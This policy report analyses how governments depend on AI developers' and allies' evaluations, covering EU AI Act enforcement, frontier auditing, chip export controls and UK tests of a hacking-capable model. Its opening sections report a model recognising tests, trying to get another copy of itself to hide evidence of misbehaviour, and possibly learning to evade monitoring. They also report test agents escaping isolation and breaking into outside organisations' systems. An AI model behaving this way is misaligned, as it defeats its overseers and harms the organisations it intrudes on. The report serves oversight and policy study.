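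METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but because the outside measurement had failed, METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's own results. A government that treated METR's report as fully independent confirmation would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

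Models can also tell when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave in a hospital or a bank. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

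METR found some of this reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly open, OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and the company had avoided training the model against its written reasoning, since such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer warning signs, because that model might have learned to evade detection. METR says ordinary testing before a release can't distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

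### The summer 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said its models had also reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). It said they happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. The company stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and notified the affected organisations four days later.

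These incidents are a problem for any government that relies on a developer's account of its tests, even if it trusts the developer completely. Anthropic appears to have believed that the models were isolated, so a regulator that relied on its description would have believed it too. A modest inspection would probably not have helped. Only three of the 141,006 runs were bad, so an inspector who read a thousand at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them, and would have needed to read roughly 29,000 for an even chance. Finding such cases requires access to the complete logs and software that can search them.

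The accounts also grew over time. A government that formed its view in July would have based it on one confirmed victim. Faisal reports that on 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

Both companies told the public about the incidents, which changed at least one official assessment. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". But Anthropic made this change after the models had reached other people's systems.

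### What the EU can now demand

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on advanced models since 2 August 2026. It can request information and demand access to a model to run its own evaluation. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of turnover and order a company to restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, wherever it has its headquarters.

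The access rules are much broader than an outside evaluator can usually negotiate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for:

- a model's source code and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system while the model is running
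- every level of access that the company's own employees have.

The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see the Commission's questions and prepare its next model for them. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, which should help with problems such as too small a token budget.

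In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must see a risk of serious damage and have initial grounds to think that a company has broken the law. In fining proceedings, by contrast, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

These powers are strong on paper, but the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and expects to use the formal powers where discussion is not enough. That approach may get information faster than a legal fight would, and it suits an office with about 40 people working on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). It also means the Commission will often start from what the developer chooses to explain.

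The Code of Practice also requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, on top of its own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is for a company that looks for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

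The first exception should rarely help a leading developer, whose new models tend to be more capable than its old ones. The second is more concerning. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, so a company could search honestly and still find nobody. If the search succeeds, the company chooses the evaluator.

Anthropic signed the Code but disclosed no outside testing of Mythos 5.1 for biological weapons. It may have used an exception, or told the AI Office more than it told the public. Another government that reads only the published card can't tell which. The rule doesn't bind companies that haven't signed, including Meta, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

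### The first requests, and the dispute over their reach

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was headed "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes that the requests were less simple than the heading suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate those models and reduce the risks.

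*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the large group had to answer questions about copyright, but only selected developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, because the European Commission had already been in close contact with some of the others.

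The AI Office's safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor models after release. The office also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. A published system card may mention that an outside organisation tested the model, but it rarely describes fully what the organisation asked for and didn't get, or which of its recommendations the company ignored.

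The Commission's panel of independent scientific experts held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the experts that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

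It isn't clear whether the two companies received a second set of questions in October or Euronews was describing the August set, since the topics are nearly the same. Either way, the AI Office had read the companies' own accounts of their testing failures and decided it needed more information. A government without the power to demand answers would have had to rely on those accounts.

Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

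Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, according to the text in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. On this reading, an internal hacking test counts as research even if it goes badly wrong.

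According to Faisal, Commission officials think the exemption no longer protects the company once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Stanciuc reports a related argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

Faisal names the Anthropic models involved as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If Anthropic tested the first two after putting them on the market, an exemption for work done before that point would be hard to apply to them. The argument for exempting the unreleased model is much stronger. Exempting such models would be unfortunate, because they can be a company's most capable, and developers tend to switch off safeguards when they test for dangerous abilities. If the lawyers who favour the narrow reading are right, the EU will rely most on the developer's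 word for the models that could do the most damage if the developer is mistaken.

### Paid outside auditors

The main proposed remedy is to have independent auditors check what developers say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors see a company's confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can use, much as accountants do with financial records. They would examine individual models as well as the company's internal use of them, its security and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor who tested only the finished model would have had little reason to notice that a partner had connected a test environment to the internet.

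Audits vary a great deal in depth, so the proposal grades them by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** matches the best of current practice and would be the baseline for all frontier AI. Auditors at this level still rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and a view of risks across the company, so they depend less on what it tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
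- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out deception by the company on any matter of substance.

A government that uses an audit should know its level, because "independently audited" can mean either that someone checked the company's paperwork or that someone looked hard for signs of lying. Nobody can yet offer the second kind of audit with full confidence.

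METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives an idea of current practice. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. Both sides informally understood that this review was meant to protect secrets, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

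So far, outside testers have mostly agreed with the developers. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's on how far Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, and METR found no reason to think GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement. These results make it less likely that a company has badly misjudged its own model, but they do not carry over to other risks, so they are of little use to a health ministry worried about biological weapons.

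Outside testing can also improve on a developer's finding without overturning it. METR's work left the verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged but showed how unreliable the usual number was, and why. The review of Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion as Anthropic but identified a test that may understate what the model can do. METR now reviews developers' risk assessments as well as testing models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists advice it has published on examining a company's internal incidents and on judging whether agents could do serious harm without being caught.

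Several American plans would have governments license private verifiers, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. A Connecticut law lets a state department approve up to five such organisations for a pilot scheme, and their certificates would help a company defend itself in court. California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further by protecting certified companies from some lawsuits.

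AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under these plans the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, so a strict verifier could lose the contract to a lenient one. The objection is stronger where a certificate also gives the company legal protection, because a lenient verdict would then make it harder for injured people to win compensation, as well as misinform regulators.

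Brundage and colleagues accept that the danger is real. They would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a public-interest body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Some signatories work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they know the practical problems well but also have an interest in the audit market growing.

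These safeguards would reduce the pressure on auditors but not remove it, because the company being audited would still pay them. AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose money when something went wrong, so it would have a reason to inspect developers carefully and charge more to those with weak safeguards.

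That incentive is attractive for losses that an insurer can pay. If an AI agent breaks into a hundred companies, they can add up their costs and claim them. A pandemic could bankrupt the insurer, and there is no record of past pandemics involving AI from which to calculate a premium. An insurer also cares only about harm for which a court would hold its customer liable, which may exclude much of the damage in other countries. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some would rather not cover them. Insurance could therefore supplement technical audits for ordinary harms, but it is poorly suited to the catastrophic harms that the thresholds address.

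EU rules also let the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The developer may raise concerns about an expert but does not make the choice. The Commission must consider any contracts between the expert and AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management or staff. This process avoids having a company choose its own evaluator, but the check on ties could rule out some of the best candidates, because evaluators learn to test frontier models largely by working with the companies that build them. Even METR's confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would presumably count as a recent contract. The regulation does not ban such ties, so the Commission will have to decide how close a tie it can accept to get an experienced evaluator.

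## How export control lists pass from international agreement into national law

Governments rely on AI companies, but they also rely on one another, as they have in export control for decades. A Finnish company that wants to sell an advanced AI chip outside the EU needs a licence because of entry 3A501.a.16 in Annex I, the EU's common control list. All 27 member states accepted that entry before it became law, whereas no government had a vote on Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons. The entry restricts access to the computing power needed to build advanced models, but a ministry can't use it to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

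### From a proposal to a licence

Most entries in Annex I begin in one of four informal groups of states. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, covers advanced electronics. Members' experts propose a technical description of an item and negotiate the wording and the cut-offs. Every member has to agree before the item goes on the list, so any member can block it. Members then apply the list through their own laws. EU states do this jointly by updating Annex I.

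Russia is one of the 42 members. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies, which also kept them out of Annex I. The 42 still agreed a small number of changes in 2024, but the chip entry was not among them. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, Russia has used its veto since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the EU responded by listing items that its own member states supported but the 42 had not agreed on.

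The EU states first committed to controlling the extra items. The Commission then turned this commitment into law with a delegated act, a measure it can adopt under a power in an existing law.

| Stage | Date for the chip entry | Who examined the risk | Who only adopted the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar talks | Not public | Government experts | Nobody, since there was no consensus |
| Commitment by the 27 EU states | Notified on 23 May 2025 | States with chip specialists | States without them |
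| Delegated act | 8 September 2025 | National experts, consulted on 12 June | The Commission |
| Objection period | The following two months | Nobody had to | Parliament and the Council |
| Direct effect | 15 November 2025 | Nobody | All 27 states |
| Licence | Each export | The national authority, for the buyer and the use | Nobody |

The first two rows cover nearly all the technical work, and outsiders can see little of it. Wassenaar members negotiate in confidence, so an exporter can't read the case for the entry or find out who proposed it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) credits national authorities with the technical expertise behind list updates but does not break this down by country. A state with no chip industry presumably contributed little.

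The later stages added political approval more than scrutiny. In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission gave the legal basis and the dates of its consultations but did not argue that these chips are dangerous. Parliament and the Council could reject the 251-page act but not amend it, and the chip entry filled about one page. Neither institution objected, and the act was published on 14 November, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. No national parliament had to vote, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state.

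States use their own judgment again when they decide on licences. In Finland, the Export Control Unit of the Ministry for Foreign Affairs has to decide whether a particular customer may have the chips, based on who the buyer is, what it will do with them and whether it might pass them on. Refusals are rare. In 2024 the EU states recorded 133,470 authorisations and notifications for dual-use exports of all kinds, and 487 denials. A small state can do this work without chip engineers, though it needs people who know the trading companies involved.

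### The number for an Nvidia chip

The entry covers any integrated circuit with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes the 2 because chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so an official can multiply the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

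Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, a widely used AI chip, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. The regulation requires the figure without sparsity, which is half that, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than two and a half times the threshold.

Whether the older A100 is on the list depends on whether sparsity is counted. Nvidia rates the chip at 624 trillion operations per second with sparsity, which would give a TPP of 9,984 and put it on the list. The correct figure is the one without sparsity, 312 trillion, which gives a TPP of 4,992 and leaves it off.

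| Chip | TPP | EU entry (6,000) | US entry (4,800) | Finland's 2024 entry (6,000 and fast links to other chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| H800, a version for China with slower links | 15,832 | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| A100 | 4,992 | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

The regulation requires officials to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so even here the government relies on a company's own number. This is much less worrying than relying on a developer's account of its biological tests, because chip makers like to advertise speed, anyone who buys the chip can measure it, and a ministry can redo the calculation in a minute.

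### Who chose 6,000

The United States set the first such threshold, 4,800, in October 2022. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), argued that the chips would help military adversaries develop advanced weapons and military AI, and so surpass the United States and its allies.

According to Mondaq, the agency added a second test a year later for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also meet a further condition. CSET suggests that officials worried about Chinese companies using larger numbers of weaker chips to train large models. Simply lowering the threshold to 1,600 would also have covered consumer gaming chips. Measurement could not have determined the American cut-off, because it was a compromise between stopping a rival and avoiding disruption to ordinary trade.

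The EU adopted the American measure but set a higher threshold of 6,000. Neither the regulation nor the memorandum explains this choice. Aalto University's *National control list* (2024), an unofficial translation, shows that Finland's national list used the same figure fourteen months earlier. Both figures probably come from the blocked Wassenaar talks, since the Commission noted in its white paper that some national lists built on discussions there. The higher threshold leaves out the A100, but nobody has said publicly whether that was the aim.

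Finland's entry also shows that a copied rule can keep a weakness that the original country has already fixed. The entry covered only chips that exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The first American rule had the same condition, and Nvidia responded with the H800, which was just as fast at calculating but had slower links. The United States dropped the condition in October 2023, but Finland's list, which took effect in September 2024, still included it and so would not have covered an H800.

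The EU entry has no such condition. Finland has kept its own entry, and *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, tells exporters to use the EU number where both apply. The Finnish entry also covers chips that calculate with analogue signals, while the EU's covers only digital processing units.

### Does Article 17(1) allow it?

An entry's number shows where the entry came from. Wassenaar items have numbers such as 3A001, and Nuclear Suppliers Group items have numbers such as 3A201. The new 500 series, first used in the 2025 update, marks items that no international group has adopted.

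The Commission's power to do this is open to question. Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation lets it amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". The Commission reads this to include commitments that Wassenaar members have made but Wassenaar has not yet added to its list.

The wording of Article 17(1) gives that reading some support, because it refers to commitments that states have accepted and doesn't mention consensus or a published list. All 27 states told the Commission they had accepted the commitments in question. The reading also had political backing. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), ministers asked the Commission to analyse whether Article 17 could serve this purpose, and rejected ordinary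 legislation as unsuitable.

Four points weigh against it:

- The Commission had written in January 2024 that the EU lacked the legal provisions for uniform controls independent of the international groups, except in very limited areas. The text of Article 17 did not change afterwards.
- The ministers noted that the EU had so far used Article 17 for controls that the groups had agreed. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) had nearly the same wording, long before Russia's veto became a problem, so its drafters were presumably thinking of agreed lists.
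- Cyprus isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it can't have accepted anything as one. This may be why the Commission wrote that the states had accepted the commitments "also as members" of Wassenaar.
- The ministers asked about adding items "temporarily", but the regulation has no expiry date.

The Commission's reading is defensible, but it gives the word "members" little meaning. If 27 states can make a Wassenaar commitment by agreeing among themselves, it's hard to see what Wassenaar adds. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected, but that does not bind the Court of Justice, and a company that failed to get a licence for a 500-series item could raise the point in a national court.

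Losing such a case would do more damage now than in 2025. Hogan Lovells expected member states to remove national controls that overlap with the new EU entries, and the Netherlands published its changes within ten days. If the court annulled the EU entries, states that had removed their own controls would have to reinstate them.

### National lists, and borrowing a neighbour's

Finland could act before the EU because Article 9 lets a member state control extra items for reasons of public security or human rights. Hogan Lovells names seven states that adopted national controls on emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. A national list binds only exporters in that state, so a buyer who fails to get a chip from a Finnish dealer could try a dealer in another EU country.

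Article 10 partly closes this gap. The Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists, and any member state can then require a licence for an item on another's list. Finland's Export Control Unit tells exporters when they must apply for one, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*. A state can therefore rely on another state's judgment for a single shipment without changing its own list, but only if it notices the shipment. The Commission concluded in 2024 that the mechanism was unlikely to produce uniform controls.

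Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, summarises the July 2026 edition, to which three states contributed:

- Spain lists a wide range of items, including ammonium nitrate, 3D printers for energetic materials, quantum computers, chip-making equipment and surveillance systems.
- The Netherlands lists chip-making equipment, including machines for lithography, deposition and etching.
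- Finland lists high-performance chips, such as graphics processors, with related computers and technology.

The Dutch list is probably the most useful for other states to borrow from. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, so Dutch officials have unusual access to people who understand them. The country also has an unusually large commercial interest in which machines are controlled. Another state can use the Dutch technical description and still judge buyers for itself.

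Governments can also control items that are on no list. Everywhere in the EU, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell it that the item may be intended for uses such as weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Article 4(3) lets a member state also require a licence when the exporter itself has grounds to suspect such a use. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) shows that sixteen states have done so, though in Belgium the requirement applies only in Flanders and Wallonia. The other eleven, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, have not.

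The sixteen include Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg and Slovenia, so a country evidently doesn't need a large technical staff to adopt the rule. The rule leaves the first judgment to the exporter, who usually knows the customer best but also wants the sale. Seven states, again counting Belgium in part, also require a licence for technical assistance with unlisted items when the authorities warn the provider about the intended use. That could matter for AI, since an engineer could help a foreign weapons programme adapt a model without sending it any files.

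### Copying from outside the EU

Britain kept much of the EU's control list after leaving the EU. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) includes a "Dual-Use List (Annex I)", which uses the EU categories, and a separate UK Dual-Use List. Having its own list lets Britain add items without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement or the EU.

The UK government notes that the EU regulation, as amended, still applies in Northern Ireland. British officials administer it there for exports to countries outside the EU. An exporter in Belfast therefore has to check the EU's entry for chips, while one in Liverpool checks the British lists. Britain has a vote on the Wassenaar items in Annex I but had none on the 500 series.

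Canada copies directly from the international groups' lists. In its guide to export controls, Global Affairs Canada gives the date of each list it has incorporated. One edition used the Wassenaar list of December 2023 and the Australia Group's list of chemical and biological items from June 2023. These dates are a useful safeguard because anyone can see whose judgment Canada is using and how old it is. They don't help with items that Russia has blocked, which Canada would have to add itself.

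### When an AI model needs an export licence

None of these lists has an entry for a general-purpose AI model that could help someone make a weapon. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found in 2026 that models, algorithms and training data can count as "software" or "technology" under the existing rules, but usually only when they are connected to another listed item.

| What the exporter sends | When it needs a licence |
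|---|---|
| A basic learning algorithm | Rarely, because it has too many other uses |
| Training data | When someone has prepared it so specifically that a listed item needs it to reach its controlled performance |
| A trained model or its weights | When it is specially designed for a listed item, or when the item needs it to reach its controlled performance |
| Software or information in the public domain | Generally never under the list |
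| Any unlisted software or technology | When it is destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use under a UN arms embargo |

For example, entry 2D352 of Annex I covers software specially designed for certain DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. An AI program made for such a machine could need a licence. A general model such as Claude Mythos 5.1, which designed DNA fragments in Anthropic's screening test, would probably fall outside the entry because it was not specially designed for any synthesiser, even if it were better at the task than such a program.

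The public-domain exemption creates a second gap. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and share, the list generally no longer applies to them, however capable the model is. This is partly practical, since a licensing requirement can't retrieve a file that thousands of people already have. But it means that export control works only before publication, and the developer normally decides whether to publish.

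Enforcement is also harder for software than for chips, because customs officers can inspect a crate of servers but a model can leave the country over the internet. SIPRI notes that authorities may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some companies and researchers don't realise they are exporters. States also differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", so the same model could need a licence in one country and not in another.

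The United States briefly tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control list entry for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California later used in SB 53. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the agency announced it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries.

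The American entry at least covered the right object, but its threshold was based on computation rather than danger, and it exempted any model with published weights. If another state had copied the entry quickly, the United States would have abandoned the original four months later. Washington next restricted access to models in June 2026, with an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two of them. Because that order applied only to Anthropic, it gave other governments no list entry to copy.

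### The case for copying, and its costs

The best reason to copy a control is that buyers can otherwise turn to whichever exporting country has the weakest rules. This is especially easy inside the EU, where goods move between countries with few checks. When Finland alone listed AI chips, a determined buyer could try the 26 other member states. A common entry removes that option, provided that national authorities are about equally careful with licences.

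Companies also gain from having one rule. Bitkom, a German industry association, asked for a more coordinated approach to end the problems caused by separate national lists. A firm that sells from several EU countries can now classify a chip once. Copying an entry also saves each ministry the difficult work of writing its own technical definition. The EU text specifies how to treat sparsity, multiple bit lengths and multiple processors on one chip, and a small licensing office could easily have missed one of these.

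The argument from shared expertise is weaker for the choice of threshold. A Finnish official can check that an H100 scores 15,832, but can't find a published reason why the threshold is 6,000 and not 4,800 or 8,000. States that were not closely involved in the negotiations have to trust the choice made by those that were.

Delay is the most visible drawback. The American control dates from October 2022, Finland's from September 2024 and the EU's from November 2025. The final stage, from the member states' commitment to the EU control's entry into force, took less than six months, so EU procedure explains only a small part of the three years. Governments spent most of that time trying and failing to agree internationally, and then looking for a way to act without agreement. The fixed threshold of 6,000 will also become outdated, because more ordinary products will reach it as chips get faster,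 and changing it will require another round of agreement.

A government that copies another country's control list can also adopt that country's strategic aims. The United States based its threshold on a judgment about military rivalry, mainly with China. China was also the largest destination for the EU's individual and general dual-use licences in 2024, with 25% of their value, although AI chips were probably a small part of that. A European government may well share the American aim, but it should decide that for itself. The Commission acknowledged in its white paper that the spread of national controls had exposed member states to "geopolitical pressure". The EU used the American formula with a different number, which shows that a government can borrow the measuring method without accepting the whole judgment behind it.

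The gap in software matters most for AI risk. A state could apply Annex I perfectly and still have no general control over the export of a dangerous model's weights. This could matter even in a country with no leading developer, because a foreign company could keep copies of its weights in a data centre there, and sending them on to a third country could count as an export from the host country.

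Finland and the EU are both reviewing their rules. *Export Control News* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, reports that the ministry sought views in June on a draft amendment to Finland's export control act, and that the European Commission opened a consultation on the whole EU regulation in August. SIPRI suggests adding list entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, but this would need agreement in Wassenaar or at EU level. It also suggests that states publish guidance on when a model counts as "specially designed" or "required" for a listed item. Finland could publish such guidance without waiting for the other 41 Wassenaar members.

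## How states depend on an ally's tests and release decisions

When a government can't test a new AI model itself, it may be able to read an ally's test results instead. In 2026 that ally was often Britain, whose AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines advanced models for the government. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and most leading developers are American. Britain therefore relies on an ally too, because the US government can press American companies to keep a model from foreign testers or order them to keep it from foreign users, and it did both in 2026.

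### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical systems, could then use the model, but everyone else had to negotiate access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes what access each party had by 3 June.

| Who | What they had |
|---|---|
| 12 Glasswing partners, mainly US technology companies and banks | Use of the model to secure their critical systems |
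| More than 40 other organisations, unnamed | The same |
| US government agencies | Access |
| UK AISI | Access for testing, with public results in April |
| The EU | An offer of access, after talks |
| The Financial Stability Board | Reportedly the promise of a briefing, made in mid-May |
| Most other governments and central banks | No access |

The Financial Stability Board brings together financial authorities from the major economies. A briefing would let them question Anthropic, but not find out whether the model can break into a payment system. The EU had only recently reported its offer, so it probably spent most of those two months in the same position as Ireland. The EU's cybersecurity agency later got the model for defensive use only. Shortly after Mythos, OpenAI restricted a hacking model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but decided to give the European Commission access and offered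 the model to defenders whose identity it had verified.

### What the British test found

One of the two kinds of test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used in April was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete a challenge at that level before April 2025.

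The institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

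These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that its performance against well-defended ones was uncertain. The scores may also understate the model's ability, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at the cap.

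The April results were out of date within about a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in mid-May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The newer version had the same name, so a ministry that had filed the April report might not have noticed that the report described an older version.

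UK AISI also did little to test Anthropic's most alarming claim, that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It had measured attacks on practice targets and listed the discovery of flaws in real-world systems as future work. A foreign government could therefore cite British evidence that the model was good at hacking, but it had to rely mostly on Anthropic for the claim about operating systems and browsers.

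Governments without access to the model could still follow UK AISI's recommendations, which included regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. But they couldn't use the model to find security holes in their own systems, as Glasswing members could, and learned only that such holes were likely. Chatham House argued that most decision-makers lacked the data, tools or networks to prepare for the next crisis, and reported worries that most governments could come to depend on US firms for cybersecurity.

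Britain's AI Security Institute also found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, models of similar ability that anyone could download would have been due between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough because Mythos was an unusually large improvement, but it gave governments without access to Mythos an idea of how long they had to prepare. Once such a model is released, these governments can test it without anyone's permission.

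### What a foreign test can't measure

If UK AISI measures a model's abilities accurately, the results are valid in any country, but the harm those abilities could do depends on local conditions that UK AISI has no reason to study.

| | What UK AISI's hacking tests tell another state | What that state has to find out at home |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Which attacks the model can carry out, and roughly at what cost | Whether the version on sale is the one UK AISI tested |
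| Infrastructure | How the model does against a weak network and a strong one | Which of its hospitals, utilities and ministries resemble each |
| Language | Very little | Whether the model's filters catch harmful requests in its own language |
| Law | Nothing | Who must report a breach, and who can order a system offline |
| Exposure | Nothing | Which organisations use the model, and for what |

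UK AISI often switches off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. An official who wants to know what an ordinary criminal could do with the public version needs a different test. For example, a filter that blocks a request in English may miss the same request in Estonian, and a test of hacking ability with the filters off can't detect this.

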